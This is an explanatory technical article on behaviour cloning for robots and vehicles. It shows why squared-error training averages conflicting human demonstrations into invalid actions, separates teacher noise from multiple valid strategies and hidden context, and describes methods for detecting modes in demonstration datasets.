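# Learning from inconsistent human demonstrations: why squared-error training averages valid behaviours, and what to do about it

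## How machines learn from human demonstrations, and why teachers are inconsistent

Imitation learning methods train a machine to do a task from recordings of someone doing it. Engineers use them when showing the task is easier than programming it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, gives driving and knot-tying as examples. An expert can demonstrate either one, but a formula that scores how well it was done is hard to write. Relying on human teachers is awkward, though, because people do not act the same way twice.

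At each moment the machine receives an *observation*, such as a camera image and the angles of a robot's joints, and responds with an *action*, such as a steering angle or a set of joint velocities. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns the observation into the action, and today it is usually a neural network. A *demonstration* is a recording of a person doing the task, stored as pairs of observation and action. A driver can produce one by driving a car that logs its cameras and steering wheel. Recording one with a robot arm takes more equipment. The teacher guides the arm by hand, operates it remotely with a joystick or virtual-reality controller, or moves a paired device that the robot follows. Liu points out in the course notes *Imitation Learning* that remote control can lag, and that a teacher who guides the arm by hand may appear in the camera's view.

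The simplest route from demonstrations to a policy is *behaviour cloning*. It treats the recorded actions as correct answers and trains the policy, by ordinary supervised learning, to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation. Training needs some measure of how wrong a prediction is, and the most common choice is *squared error*, the square of the distance between the predicted action and the recorded one. With N recorded pairs of observation s and action a, training looks for the policy π that makes this quantity smallest:

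(1/N) · Σ ‖aᵢ − π(sᵢ)‖²

If the teacher steered 0.5 and the policy predicts 0.3, the error is 0.2 and the penalty is its square, 0.04. Doubling the error quadruples the penalty. When the recorded actions for one observation conflict, the prediction with the lowest total penalty is their average, which is why inconsistent teachers matter so much in this kind of training.

Many robot policies predict an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions, instead of one action at a time. Chunks make the motion more coherent and give the policy more time to compute each decision, but the machine reacts late if something changes partway through. A common compromise is to predict a chunk, carry out only the first few actions, then predict a new chunk from a fresh observation. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at the task by the trained policy. A *correction* is feedback that a person gives while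 the machine acts, either the right action or only a direction of change, such as "further left".

### ALVINN, an early cloned driver

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, steered a modified Chevrolet van called the Navlab. The first version, which Pomerleau described in *ALVINN* (1988), took in a tiny camera image and a coarse laser range scan and passed them through 29 hidden units to 45 direction units, each standing for a turn of a certain sharpness. Pomerleau trained this version on 1,200 computer-generated road scenes, without a human driver. The correct answer for each scene was the turn that would bring the van to the road's centre seven metres ahead. (Osa and colleagues write that this version learned from recorded steering, but the 1988 paper contradicts them.) The trained network drove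 the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus.

By 1990 a human driver had replaced the simulator. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a simple form of behaviour cloning, in which a person drove the van at about four miles per hour while the network learned to predict the person's current steering direction from the latest camera image. After roughly five minutes, the network could drive the road by itself at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's maximum speed.

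Pomerleau also saw a problem that arises even when the teacher is perfectly consistent. A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings never show how to get back there. A policy that drifts slightly encounters unfamiliar views, makes larger mistakes and drifts further. This is called *compounding error*. In the standard analysis that Liu summarises, a small error rate ε per step can produce a total error that grows with ε times the square of the number of steps. Pomerleau addressed the problem by shifting and rotating each image in software to create 14 extra views with adjusted steering targets.

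### A vehicle and an obstacle

An invented example helps distinguish the sources of inconsistency. A vehicle approaches an obstacle in the middle of its path, with room to pass on either side. The action is a single number, the steering command, where −0.5 takes the vehicle past on the left, +0.5 takes it past on the right, and 0 drives it into the obstacle.

The teachers steer slightly unsteadily. When a teacher means to steer −0.5, the recorded value varies around −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so about 95% of the recordings fall between −0.7 and −0.3. Recordings vary by the same amount when the teacher means to steer +0.5. A command of 0 is five standard deviations from either intended value. If the variation is normally distributed, unsteadiness alone would produce an error that large less than once in a million attempts.

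Two recordings of this scene can still show different actions. The teacher may have controlled the vehicle imprecisely, preferred a different action, or seen something the vehicle's sensors could not detect.

### Execution error

Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, write the recorded action as a = a* + ε, where a* is the action the teacher meant to show and ε is an error from an unknown distribution that can differ from one situation to the next. In their robot example, people teach an arm to play air hockey. Teachers miss the puck, press the wrong joystick button or take a roundabout path to the target. Some are not paying full attention, and some are struggling with a control interface that responds with a delay. The teacher may have a simple rule in mind, but the errors make it look more complicated.

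Drivers make such errors too, and ALVINN's training scheme had to allow for them. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a version in which the network trained on a store of 200 road scenes, with 15 new scenes replacing 15 old ones in every cycle. Ten of the discarded scenes were those whose steering the network already predicted best, which kept long straight stretches from dominating the store. But the network could never predict the steering well for a scene recorded while the driver briefly steered the wrong way. Under that rule alone, such scenes would have stayed in the store and gradually filled it, so Pomerleau chose the other five scenes to discard at random.

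*Teacher noise* is variation that neither the observation nor a choice between valid behaviours explains. Tremor is the mildest form because it pushes left as often as right, so it mostly averages out. Recordings of −0.43, −0.52 and −0.58 average −0.51, close to what the teacher intended. Other execution errors lean in one direction. A habitual overshoot, for example, stays in the average however many recordings someone collects. A delay pairs each action with a later observation than the one the teacher was reacting to. When the teacher pauses to think, the recording contains a run of "do nothing" examples at a spot where the machine has no reason to stop.

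### Several valid ways to act

Teachers can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. In the Push-T task, a robot arm has to push a T-shaped block. In one analysis, *PRISM* (2026) held the block fixed and moved the arm's starting point along the top edge of the T. Within the same dataset, most demonstrations push in the same direction near the corners, but they split between left and right pushes near the centre.

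ALVINN had a similar problem when driving at forks in the road. Either branch was a reasonable choice, and the 1988 network sometimes activated two groups of direction units at once, one for each branch. The van followed the most active unit, and Pomerleau reports that the steering often oscillated as a result. The ambiguity came from the road rather than from disagreement between teachers, since this version learned from simulated roads.

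Valid demonstrations can differ in more ways than going left or right. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) distinguishes tasks whose goals a teacher can complete in any order from tasks where teachers reach the same goal by different paths. Demonstrations on a robot arm can also differ because the arm can often reach the same hand position with quite different joint settings.

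Data of this kind are *multimodal*, and each cluster of actions is a *mode*. (Elsewhere in AI, "multimodal" usually describes systems that combine images, text and sound.) *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) defines the term exactly. For an observation s, the demonstrated actions fall into K(s) sets, each representing one valid strategy, with a gap greater than zero between any two sets. If K(s) is 1, the data are unimodal at that observation. At the obstacle, K is 2, with one set around −0.5 and the other around +0.5. Real recordings sometimes include actions in the gap, so the practical test is whether the gap is nearly empty.

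The definition applies to one observation at a time. A driver who steers left in left-hand bends and right in right-hand bends produces two clusters of steering commands over a whole journey, but only one for any particular view of the road, so squared error handles this data well. A wide spread does not make data multimodal either, since a very shaky teacher who always means to pass on the left produces one broad cluster.

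### Hidden context

Separate clusters can also appear when only one of the actions was right at the time. Datres and colleagues list personal style, equally good choices, and factors missing from the observation among the sources of multimodal data. A teacher who responds to one of these missing factors is behaving sensibly, but the recording does not contain the reason.

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) describes a human operator who sees where a block lies and chooses which arm to use before the block comes into the robot camera's view. The recording then shows one arm or the other starting to move for no visible reason, and more data of the same kind cannot make up for the missing signal. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), a study of remotely operated robot hands, makes the general point that demonstrations must be consistent with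 respect to what the policy observes. An operator guided by cues on a display may repeat a movement faithfully and still produce data that look erratic without those cues.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, consider highway driving data that drones collect. The drones record the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver also watches. In the paper's toy model, every quantity is 0 or 1, and the right action depends on the traffic and the tail light together. The driver sees both and always earns the full reward of 1. In the drone data, however, the driver's action looks like a coin toss whatever the traffic is doing. A policy that copies those frequencies perfectly still earns only 0.5 on average.

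A missing sensor does not cause this damage if the rest of the recorded observation carries the same information. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a driver who reacts to car horns, while the dataset holds only images. In the paper's toy model, the positions of the surrounding cars determine the horn, so a learner that can see in front, behind and to the side can work out what the driver heard and match the driver exactly. Without the side view, every possible policy drops to 0.5.

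Hidden context can also mislead a policy when the demonstrations look consistent. Osa and colleagues mention an expert who demonstrates a task by going around an obstacle that the robot cannot observe. The robot learns the detour and repeats it even when the obstacle is gone.

Some hidden factors are invisible to the expert as well. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats these separately, as noise that affects both the situation and the action. An example would be a gust of wind that moves the car and jerks the wheel. This is closer to execution error, because the expert didn't choose the resulting movement and a policy shouldn't copy it.

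### Why the cause matters for the remedy

Suppose half of the recorded commands at the obstacle lie near −0.5 and half near +0.5. If the teachers differed only in preference, both sides are safe. The policy can always pass on the left, always pass on the right or pick a side at random, as long as it does not output a value in between.

Now suppose that in every demonstration a cyclist was coming up on one side, equally often the left and the right, and the teacher steered to the other side. The steering numbers are the same as before, and the vehicle's forward-facing camera missed the cyclists. But a policy that picks a side at random now turns towards a cyclist half of the time, and so does one that always goes left. No choice of policy or loss fixes this. Someone has to record the cyclist, perhaps with another camera, or arrange the demonstrations so that the teacher decides from the same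 view as the machine.

Tremor calls for a different response. Averaging −0.43 and −0.58 brings the policy closer to what the teacher meant, whereas a policy flexible enough to reproduce every recorded value can also reproduce the shaking. Averaging helps here because both values belong to one cluster, but the same operation causes a collision when it combines values from two clusters.

Datasets usually contain several kinds of inconsistency. *From Noise to Control* (2026) shows demonstrations of a real robot opening a drawer in several distinct ways, and the paths vary considerably within each way. This scatter is much larger than in two simulated tasks, which the paper attributes to imprecise remote control and the physics of real contact. The obstacle example has the same structure when both kinds of teacher contribute, with two clusters that each have a standard deviation of 0.1. If a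 few of those teachers were also avoiding cyclists, it would be impossible to identify them from the steering commands alone.

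## What squared error does with conflicting demonstrations

When several teachers face the same observation s, the *conditional mean* m(s) = E[a | s] is the average of all the actions a they took there. A *regression policy* outputs a single action and trains on squared or absolute error. With squared error, enough data and a flexible enough network, it outputs the conditional mean at every observation. *Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) proves this in a few lines and also gives the size of the error that training can never remove.

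### Splitting the loss

Take one observation and write the error as a detour through the mean:

a − π(s) = (a − m(s)) + (m(s) − π(s))

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product. Now average over the teachers' actions. The bracket m(s) − π(s) stays fixed, because it does not depend on which recording one picks. The bracket a − m(s) averages zero, because m(s) is the centre of the recorded actions. So the product averages zero too, which leaves

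E[‖a − π(s)‖² | s] = ‖π(s) − m(s)‖² + Var(a | s)

The conditional variance, Var(a | s), is the average squared distance between the actions recorded in state s and their mean, m(s). It does not depend on the policy, so training cannot change it, and it is called the *irreducible error*. Training can only reduce the distance between π(s) and m(s), and the loss is lowest when that distance is zero.

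The error is irreducible only for a given set of sensors. A camera that showed the cyclist would lower it.

When the actions form modes, the variance splits once more. Let pₖ be the share of demonstrations in mode k, mₖ their average and σₖ² their variance. Then

Var(a | s) = Σ pₖ σₖ² + Σ pₖ ‖mₖ − m(s)‖²

The sum containing σₖ² is the variance within modes, such as that caused by tremor. The other sum is the variance between modes, which grows as the strategies move apart. *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this split to argue for policies that select a mode first and then fill in the details. It shows that such a policy has a lower minimum squared error whenever the variance between modes is above zero, but this holds only if the policy selects the mode the teacher used in that particular recording. No function of the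 observation alone can have an expected squared error below Var(a | s), so a policy that has to guess the side may drive better without reducing this error.

### The obstacle in numbers

In the obstacle example, the teachers aim to steer −0.5 or +0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If half of them pass on each side, the mean is 0. Each intended command is 0.5 from the mean, so the variance between modes is 0.25. The variance within modes is 0.1², or 0.01. A policy that outputs 0 hits the obstacle and has a loss of 0.26, the sum of the two variances. A policy that always passes on the left avoids the obstacle but has about twice the loss, 0.51, because its squared distance from the mean adds another 0.25.

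If 70% of the teachers go left, the mean is 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.2. The variance between modes is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, so the lowest possible loss is 0.22, while always passing on the left gives a loss of 0.31. A command of −0.2 is at least three standard deviations from what any teacher intended. It turns the vehicle left, but less than the teachers who went left thought necessary.

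| What the policy does | Loss, half of teachers go left | Loss, 70% go left |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the mean (0 or −0.2) | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Always steers −0.5 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Always steers +0.5 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Copies a randomly chosen teacher | 0.52 | 0.44 |

A policy that copies a randomly chosen teacher has an expected squared error of exactly twice the variance of the demonstrations, because its choice varies as much as the recording it is compared with. If the teachers were evenly split, a policy that reproduced their behaviour perfectly would have the worst score in the table.

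Training moves the policy to the middle even when it starts from a valid behaviour. Suppose the policy currently outputs −0.5. Recordings of left passes pull the output slightly in both directions, and these pulls cancel out. Every recording of a right pass pulls it strongly to the right, because the pull of squared error grows in proportion to the distance. The pulls balance only when the output reaches 0.

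More data makes this worse. The average of N recordings scatters around 0 with a standard deviation of √(0.26/N), which is 0.16 for ten recordings and 0.005 for ten thousand. If eight of ten recordings happen to go left, the vehicle might miss the obstacle, but with ten thousand recordings the average is so close to 0 that the vehicle steers straight at the obstacle.

*Mode averaging* means predicting an action that falls between two modes and that no demonstrator would take. *Mode collapse* usually means producing only one of the modes in the data, such as always passing on the left, though some papers also describe mode averaging as a collapse.

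Hudson, Durugkar and colleagues (2022), in *ABC*, tested this in a small simulated world. An agent starts in one corner and can head for either of two others, and touching a square in the middle ends the attempt. Behaviour cloning earned an average reward of 758 from 1,000 demonstrations of one route and 779 from 1,000 of the other, but only 0.22 from the combined 2,000. They deliberately put the square in the middle, so the experiment shows how much damage averaging can do, but not how often such damage occurs.

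Datres and colleagues give the example of inverse kinematics, the problem of finding joint angles that put a robot arm's hand at a chosen point. An arm that moves in a plane and has two links of equal length can reach a point 1.4 link lengths from its shoulder by bending its elbow about 90 degrees in either direction. Averaging the two sets of joint angles gives a straight elbow, so the arm points in the right direction but the hand ends up 2 link lengths from the shoulder.

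### When averaging is what one wants

If every teacher passes on the left, the variance between modes disappears and the irreducible error is 0.01, all of it from tremor, so a single recording is typically off by 0.1. If the errors are independent and average zero, the mean of ten recordings is off by 0.1/√10, or about 0.03, and the mean of a hundred by 0.01. Because squared-error training fits this mean, the policy can steer more steadily than any of its teachers.

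The same principle works well outside robotics. *Noise2Noise* (2018) trains networks to denoise images using other noisy images as targets. Adding zero-mean noise to the targets does not change what the network learns from unlimited data. With limited data, the noise adds variance to the result that is inversely proportional to the number of training samples.

A robot rarely sees exactly the same camera image twice, so in practice the network averages the actions recorded for similar observations. The number of recordings similar enough to require nearly the same action therefore matters more than the total. Ten thousand recordings spread over a kitchen may include only a handful of the gripper closing on a cup.

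The averaged policy still has a loss of about 0.01 on new recordings, because the teachers in those recordings shake too. Both an excellent policy and one that drives into obstacles can therefore have a loss that levels off above zero.

### The Gaussian behind squared error

Squared error also has a statistical interpretation. Maximum likelihood training picks the policy under which the recorded actions are most probable. Assume that the actions scatter around π(s) in a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation σ. For a single-number action, the negative logarithm of the probability density is then

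−log p(a | s) = (a − π(s))² / (2σ²) + log σ + constant

If σ is fixed, the squared error is the only term in the log-likelihood that depends on the policy, so maximising the likelihood and minimising squared error give the same policy. The method suits the data if and only if the teachers' actions form a single bell curve of constant width.

Bishop points out that least squares finds the mean of any distribution, Gaussian or not, but cannot distinguish a Gaussian from another distribution with the same mean and variance. For example, one very unsteady teacher who steers around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.51 produces the same optimal policy and the same loss as two careful groups of teachers who pass on opposite sides.

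Letting training choose σ as well improves the fit but leaves the centre of the distribution at 0. The best value of σ² equals the remaining squared error, which is 0.26 at the even split, so σ grows from 0.1 to 0.51. The average negative log-likelihood drops from 11.6 to 0.7, but the density at 0 is 1.6 times as high as at −0.5 or +0.5. The vehicle hits the obstacle if it executes the mean. If it samples a command from the distribution instead, about 30% of its commands fall within 0.2 of straight ahead, where the teachers steered less than once in 700 recordings. Another 17% are sharper than 0.7 in either direction.

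A network can also predict a separate σ for each observation. This helps find observations where the teachers disagree. Because the loss divides each squared error by σ², those observations also get less weight in training. But a large σ can come from either tremor or two good routes, and σ alone doesn't distinguish them.

A larger network does not help either. Liu distinguishes two kinds of expressivity: how complicated a function of the observation the network can compute, and what shapes its output distribution can take. Extra layers let the network compute more complicated functions, so they can give a more accurate mean, but a single Gaussian has one peak however many layers produce it. To separate the modes, the network needs an output distribution with several peaks, such as the mixture of Gaussians that Bishop proposed.

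### Absolute error and the median

Some robot policies train on the absolute difference |a − π(s)| instead. The best prediction is then the median, the value with half of the recorded actions on each side. Moving the prediction slightly to the right increases the error by the size of the move for every recorded action on the left and reduces it by the same amount for every one on the right, however far away the actions are. The total error is therefore lowest when both sides have the same number of actions.

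This makes the median resistant to stray values. If nine teachers in ten pass on the left and the tenth mistakenly steers at about +0.5, the mean moves to −0.40 while the median stays at about −0.49. *Noise2Noise* uses this to repair images in which up to half the content is outliers.

Absolute error also changes the result at the obstacle. With 70% going left, the median is about −0.44, well inside the left-hand mode. At an even split it is 0, and the vehicle crashes again. The loss barely differs between commands here, since any value in the gap gives a loss of almost exactly 0.5, compared with 0.54 for passing on the left. With only 51% going left, the median moves to −0.29, at the inner edge of the left-hand mode.

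Most actions consist of several numbers, and training with absolute error predicts the median of each one separately. Suppose an arm can do a task in three equally common ways, each of which moves a different joint by one unit and leaves the other two still. Each joint is still in two thirds of the recordings, so all three medians are 0 and the arm doesn't move.

Still, medians can work very well. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile Head for Vision-Language-Action Models*, built a robot policy on a network pretrained on images and text, and by default it executes the median action. It averaged 99.3% success on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the highest in their comparison. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) also trains on absolute error and suggests that this may smooth out noise in the demonstrations, but warns that the method may struggle where several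 actions are valid. Its own demonstrations followed one consistent strategy per task, so its results provide little evidence about conflicting demonstrations.

A direct comparison does not favour the median. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compares squared error with absolute error by fine-tuning the same pretrained policy with each and testing it on four groups of LIBERO tasks. Squared error had the higher success rate on three of them. The largest difference was on the long tasks, where squared error reached 78.0% and absolute error 62.4%. Absolute error was ahead only on the tasks that vary the object, by 95.2% to 92.6%.

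### When the middle does no harm

Averaging two strategies is harmless if the actions between them also work. If one teacher reaches for a cup quickly and another slowly, a medium speed will do. The distance between the strategies does not determine whether the intermediate actions work. The demonstrations do not show this either, because nobody recorded what happens when those actions are taken.

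Pan and colleagues tested averaging on policies that sample actions from a learned distribution. At each step, they executed the average of 64 sampled actions instead of a single sample. Success fell from 97% to 95% on Push-T, from 99% to 97% in a simulated kitchen and from 80% to 76% on a tool-hanging task. They conclude that the policies had not learned distinct modes on these tasks. But when they constructed data with two behaviours at exactly the same state, a regression policy produced actions between the two.

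Their explanation is that observations have many dimensions and demonstrations are few, so two conflicting actions rarely occur at nearly the same observation. The network can then fit both by switching quickly between them as the view changes. At the obstacle, it might learn to pass on the left whenever the vehicle starts slightly left of centre and on the right otherwise. One has to check real datasets to find out how often they contain true conflicts.

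The machine's own movement can also break a tie between conflicting demonstrations. In *Behavior Transformers*, Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues (2022) trained a squared-error policy on 100 demonstrations in CARLA, a driving simulator. Half of the demonstrations went left around a building and half went right. The policy reached the goal in 98% of attempts and went right every time, probably because its first commands moved the car slightly to the right. The views there came mostly from demonstrations that went right, so the average command also pointed right. Following only one of the demonstrated routes is a case of mode collapse, which did no harm here because both routes lead to the goal.

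The same kind of policy failed on two other datasets that contain several strategies, never pushing a block into a target square and completing no tasks in a simulated kitchen. Part of the failure was due to the network, which was much simpler than the transformer that Shafiullah and colleagues proposed. A better comparison keeps the transformer and removes only its ability to choose between separate groups of actions. This change cut the score to a quarter of the full model's on block pushing and about two-thirds in the kitchen, but only to 94% in CARLA.

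### Noise that does not average out

The calculation with ten recordings assumed errors that are independent and average zero at each observation. Human errors often don't meet those conditions.

A constant error is impossible to detect from the recordings. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* models each recorded action as the expert's choice plus noise that averages zero. This assumption loses no generality, because any constant error can be treated as part of the expert's policy. A teacher who oversteers by 0.05 and one who wants to steer 0.05 further produce identical data, so no loss function can distinguish them.

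Bad recordings cause bias too, even when they look balanced. Hudson and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot on 200 expert recordings, then added 100 recordings of random actions. The reward from behaviour cloning fell from 631 to 10. Averaging cancels errors only if they are centred on the expert's action, and random actions spread evenly around zero usually aren't. If a teacher always steers −0.5 and one recording in ten contains a random value between −1 and 1, the mean moves to −0.45. Hudson and colleagues' own method, which is designed to find the most common action instead of the mean, still earned 527.

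Perfectly consistent demonstrations can also teach the wrong rule. *Learning from an Imitable Teacher* (2026), an entry in a robot manipulation competition, used an automated teacher that always began pushing a switch from 4 cm above the contact point. In those recordings, "push down 4 cm" and "push down to the switch" are the same action, so squared error cannot favour the right rule. The trained policy learned to push down 4 cm, so when it started its push 10 mm off, it finished 11 mm off and missed the contact requirement.

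Noise in the observation, unlike noise in the action, makes a trained policy respond less to what it observes. Suppose the teacher sees exactly where an object is, but the dataset records only a noisy measurement of its position. The robot's own position also helps predict where the object is, because the teacher has been moving the robot towards it. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) finds that a trained policy acts on a guess based on the robot's position, adjusted only part of the way towards the measurement. The fraction is V / (V + N), where V is the error variance of the guess and N is the variance of the measurement noise. If the guess is typically off by 6 mm and the measurement by 12 mm, the fraction is 36 / (36 + 144), or 0.2. If the object moves 10 mm, the action then changes as if it had moved 2 mm. In the paper's experiments with 12 mm of noise, the policies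 kept 23% of their normal sensitivity to the object's position. More recordings do not restore this sensitivity, because discounting an unreliable measurement minimises the squared error.

#### Noise that lasts

*Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies disturbances that persist over several steps, such as steady wind for a quadcopter pilot or sticky brakes for a driver. The problem is that a lasting disturbance changes the current action and has already changed the observation paired with it.

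A simplified version of their model shows the effect. Let s be a vehicle's distance to the right of the lane centre, and suppose the teacher always tries to remove the whole offset in one step, so the intended action is −s. Each gust of wind u pushes the vehicle for two steps:

aₜ = −sₜ + uₜ + uₜ₋₁

The action shifts the vehicle, so the next offset is sₜ + aₜ. The teacher's correction cancels the old offset and leaves only the wind. The offset at time t is therefore

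sₜ = uₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₂

The gust uₜ₋₁ appears in both equations. If the gusts are independent, equally strong and average zero, then on average half of any offset comes from uₜ₋₁, which is still pushing. The average recorded action at offset sₜ is therefore −sₜ + sₜ/2 = −sₜ/2. The cloned policy corrects only half of each offset, however many recordings it is trained on. In the same wind, its typical distance from the centre is about 40% larger than the teacher's, yet its loss is lower than that of the teacher's own rule (1.5 compared with 2 if each gust has a variance of 1).

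If each gust lasted only one step, no gust would affect both the offset and the new action, so behaviour cloning would recover −s correctly. Disturbances that move the vehicle don't bias the average if they end before the next action.

Swamy and colleagues correct for lasting noise with *instrumental variables*, a method from econometrics. It uses a quantity that affects the current observation but is unrelated to the shared disturbance. The previous offset qualifies because it existed before the gust uₜ₋₁ arrived. In the example, when the previous offset is larger by 1, the current offset is larger by ½ on average and the action is smaller by ½. Dividing the change in the action by the change in the current offset gives −1, the teacher's true rule.

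On three simulated control tasks with artificial noise, two versions of this method matched the expert more closely than behaviour cloning did. A large gap between the corrected policy and the cloned one at some observation suggests lasting noise there. But the longer the noise lasts, the older the observations the method must use, and older observations are less informative about the current one. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* requires an upper limit on how long the noise lasts, because noise that persists through a whole recording cannot be distinguished from the expert's intention.

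### When the policy cannot express the teacher

A policy can also miss the mean because of *misspecification error*, which occurs when no setting of its parameters produces the right function. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from error due to too few demonstrations and error due to an optimiser that fails to find the best parameters. In the decomposition of squared error, all three contribute to the distance between π(s) and m(s).

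Misspecification can look just like mode averaging. Suppose the obstacle's sideways position x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and a teacher always steers −0.5 when the obstacle is right of centre and +0.5 when it is left of centre. The teacher's variance is zero at every observation. If the policy can only multiply x by a constant, the best it can do is −0.75x, with an average loss of 0.0625. For an obstacle at x = 0.1 it steers −0.075, almost straight ahead, although the teacher always steers −0.5 there. A more flexible network fixes this, but it would not change the result if teachers really had split between left and right.

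Espinosa-Dice and colleagues call misspecification error irreducible because more data or computation can't remove it while the set of available policies stays the same. Changing the network can remove it, but some causes lie in the hardware. A humanoid robot's body differs from a person's, so the robot may be unable to copy a human movement. A robot arm without a sense of touch may bring a peg to a hole but fail to insert it the way a person does.

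A demonstrator can perceive things that the learner cannot, as when a human driver understands a hand gesture that the car cannot recognise. In the squared-error decomposition, such hidden context raises the conditional variance.

One way to tell these causes apart is to train a more flexible network and compare the two networks' losses on held-out demonstrations. Training loss is unreliable for this because a large network can memorise every tremor when each observation occurs only once. If the more flexible network has a lower held-out loss, the smaller network was part of the problem. If the losses are the same, the remaining error may well come from variation in the recordings, but the loss alone is not enough to tell whether that variation comes from tremor, a choice of routes or a signal the sensors missed.

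## Checking whether a dataset contains noise, several valid behaviours, or neither

Finding out why recordings vary requires comparing what teachers did in similar situations, preferably before choosing a remedy.

### Counting modes among similar observations

The basic check takes one moment in a demonstration, finds moments in other demonstrations where the observation was nearly the same, and compares the action chunks that followed. If the chunks form a single cluster, the teachers agreed, apart from some scatter. If they form separate clusters, the teachers chose differently or reacted to something that wasn't recorded.

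Datres and colleagues turned this check into an estimator that needs no labels:

1. Pick a recorded state as the query. In every other demonstration of the same task, find the state closest to it, and keep those within a fixed radius.
2. Take the chunk of actions that follows each of these states. Compress each chunk to two numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the chunks differ most.
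3. Fit a mixture of Gaussians, a sum of several bell curves, to the states and compressed chunks together.
4. Calculate from this mixture how the chunks are distributed at the exact query state.
5. Draw 4,096 samples from that distribution and move each one uphill to the nearest peak. Every peak that attracts at least 2.5% of the samples counts as a mode.

Each demonstration contributes only one state. Consecutive frames are almost identical, so including several would count one teacher's decision many times. The state is a short list of numbers, such as the position of the robot's hand, not a camera image.

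The fourth step prevents the common mistake of treating differences in starting position as disagreement between teachers. Suppose some neighbouring recordings start slightly left of the query and others slightly right, and every teacher steers back to the centre. The pooled commands form two clusters, although the teachers never disagreed. Fitting states and actions together shows that the command depends on the starting position, and only one peak remains at the query. The last step counts peaks instead of Gaussians because a single long, curved cluster may take several Gaussians to describe.

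The estimator also reports the *entropy* of the modes, which measures how evenly the demonstrations are spread across them. If a share pₖ of the demonstrations falls in mode k, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

At the obstacle, an even split between left and right gives two modes and an entropy of 1 bit. A 70/30 split also gives two modes, but the entropy is 0.88 bits. If one teacher in twenty turns right and the rest turn left, there are still two modes, but the entropy is only 0.29 bits. A second mode with so little weight may be a mistake, so someone should watch those recordings before treating it as a strategy.

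A small neighbourhood can easily miss a mode. If 10% of teachers take a second route, ten neighbouring demonstrations will contain no example of it 35% of the time. With thirty neighbours, this drops to 4%.

### Estimates for common robot datasets

Datres and colleagues first tried the estimator on four synthetic navigation tasks where they knew the number of routes. It gave 2.00 and 4.00 for the tasks with two and four routes, and 15.97 and 15.92 for the two tasks with sixteen. The conditions were favourable because each task had a fixed layout and 1,000 demonstrations, the queries came from the starting states, and each chunk covered the whole route. Robot datasets have fewer close neighbours, and their chunks cover only a small part of the task.

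They then sampled about 1,000 states from each of several robot datasets. Meta-World contains 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated arm. In UR3 BlockPush, a simulated arm pushes two blocks to two targets in either order. In Kitchen, each demonstration completes four subtasks, such as opening a cabinet or turning a knob, in any order.

| Dataset | Demonstrations | Modes, 10-action chunks | Modes, 30-action chunks |
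|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 206 | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| LIBERO | 1,693 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Meta-World | 2,500 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| UR3 BlockPush | 600 | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Kitchen | 566 | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| Tissue grasping (real robot) | 90 | 1.47 | 2.27 |

The simulated datasets average surprisingly few modes per state, given that researchers have used several of them to test policies designed for multimodal data. If no Kitchen state has more than two modes, its average of 1.23 means that 23% of the states have two. Even an average close to 1 can hide a serious problem. If one state in fifty has two modes, the average is only 1.02, yet every attempt may have to pass through such a state. Datres and colleagues note that the ambiguity may be concentrated at the start of a task or where paths branch. It therefore makes sense to list the states with the highest entropy and watch the recordings they come from.

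The count also depends on the chunk length. A short chunk can end before two routes have separated, which would explain why the count for tissue grasping rises from 1.47 to 2.27 with longer chunks. A long chunk can combine several decisions. One synthetic task has two left-or-right choices in a row, so a chunk covering both has four modes. The most useful chunk length for the count is the one the policy will predict. Datres and colleagues trained their robot policies on chunks of ten actions, so 1.47 describes the data those policies learned from, even though 2.27 is closer to the two strategies the teachers used.

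The estimate can also depend on the radius. The standard setting of 0.5 is quite loose, counting two states as similar if their coordinates differ by about half a standard deviation or less. With a radius of 0.3, the Kitchen estimate falls to 1.000 for both chunk lengths. This could mean that the closest demonstrations agree, or that the neighbourhoods contain too few demonstrations to show a second mode, so it helps to check the number of neighbours alongside the estimate. The tissue-grasping estimate for 30 actions is 2.27 at all three radii tested.

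### Tissue grasping, where averaging fails

Datres and colleagues designed the tissue-grasping task so that valid demonstrations would conflict. A surgical robot has to grasp a piece of bowel in a model abdomen without touching a sensitive area, which represents something like a tumour. The robot can grasp safely on either side of this area, and teachers recorded 45 demonstrations for each side. The policy's only inputs are the position of the instrument's tip and whether the gripper is open, so nothing in the observation favours one side at the start.

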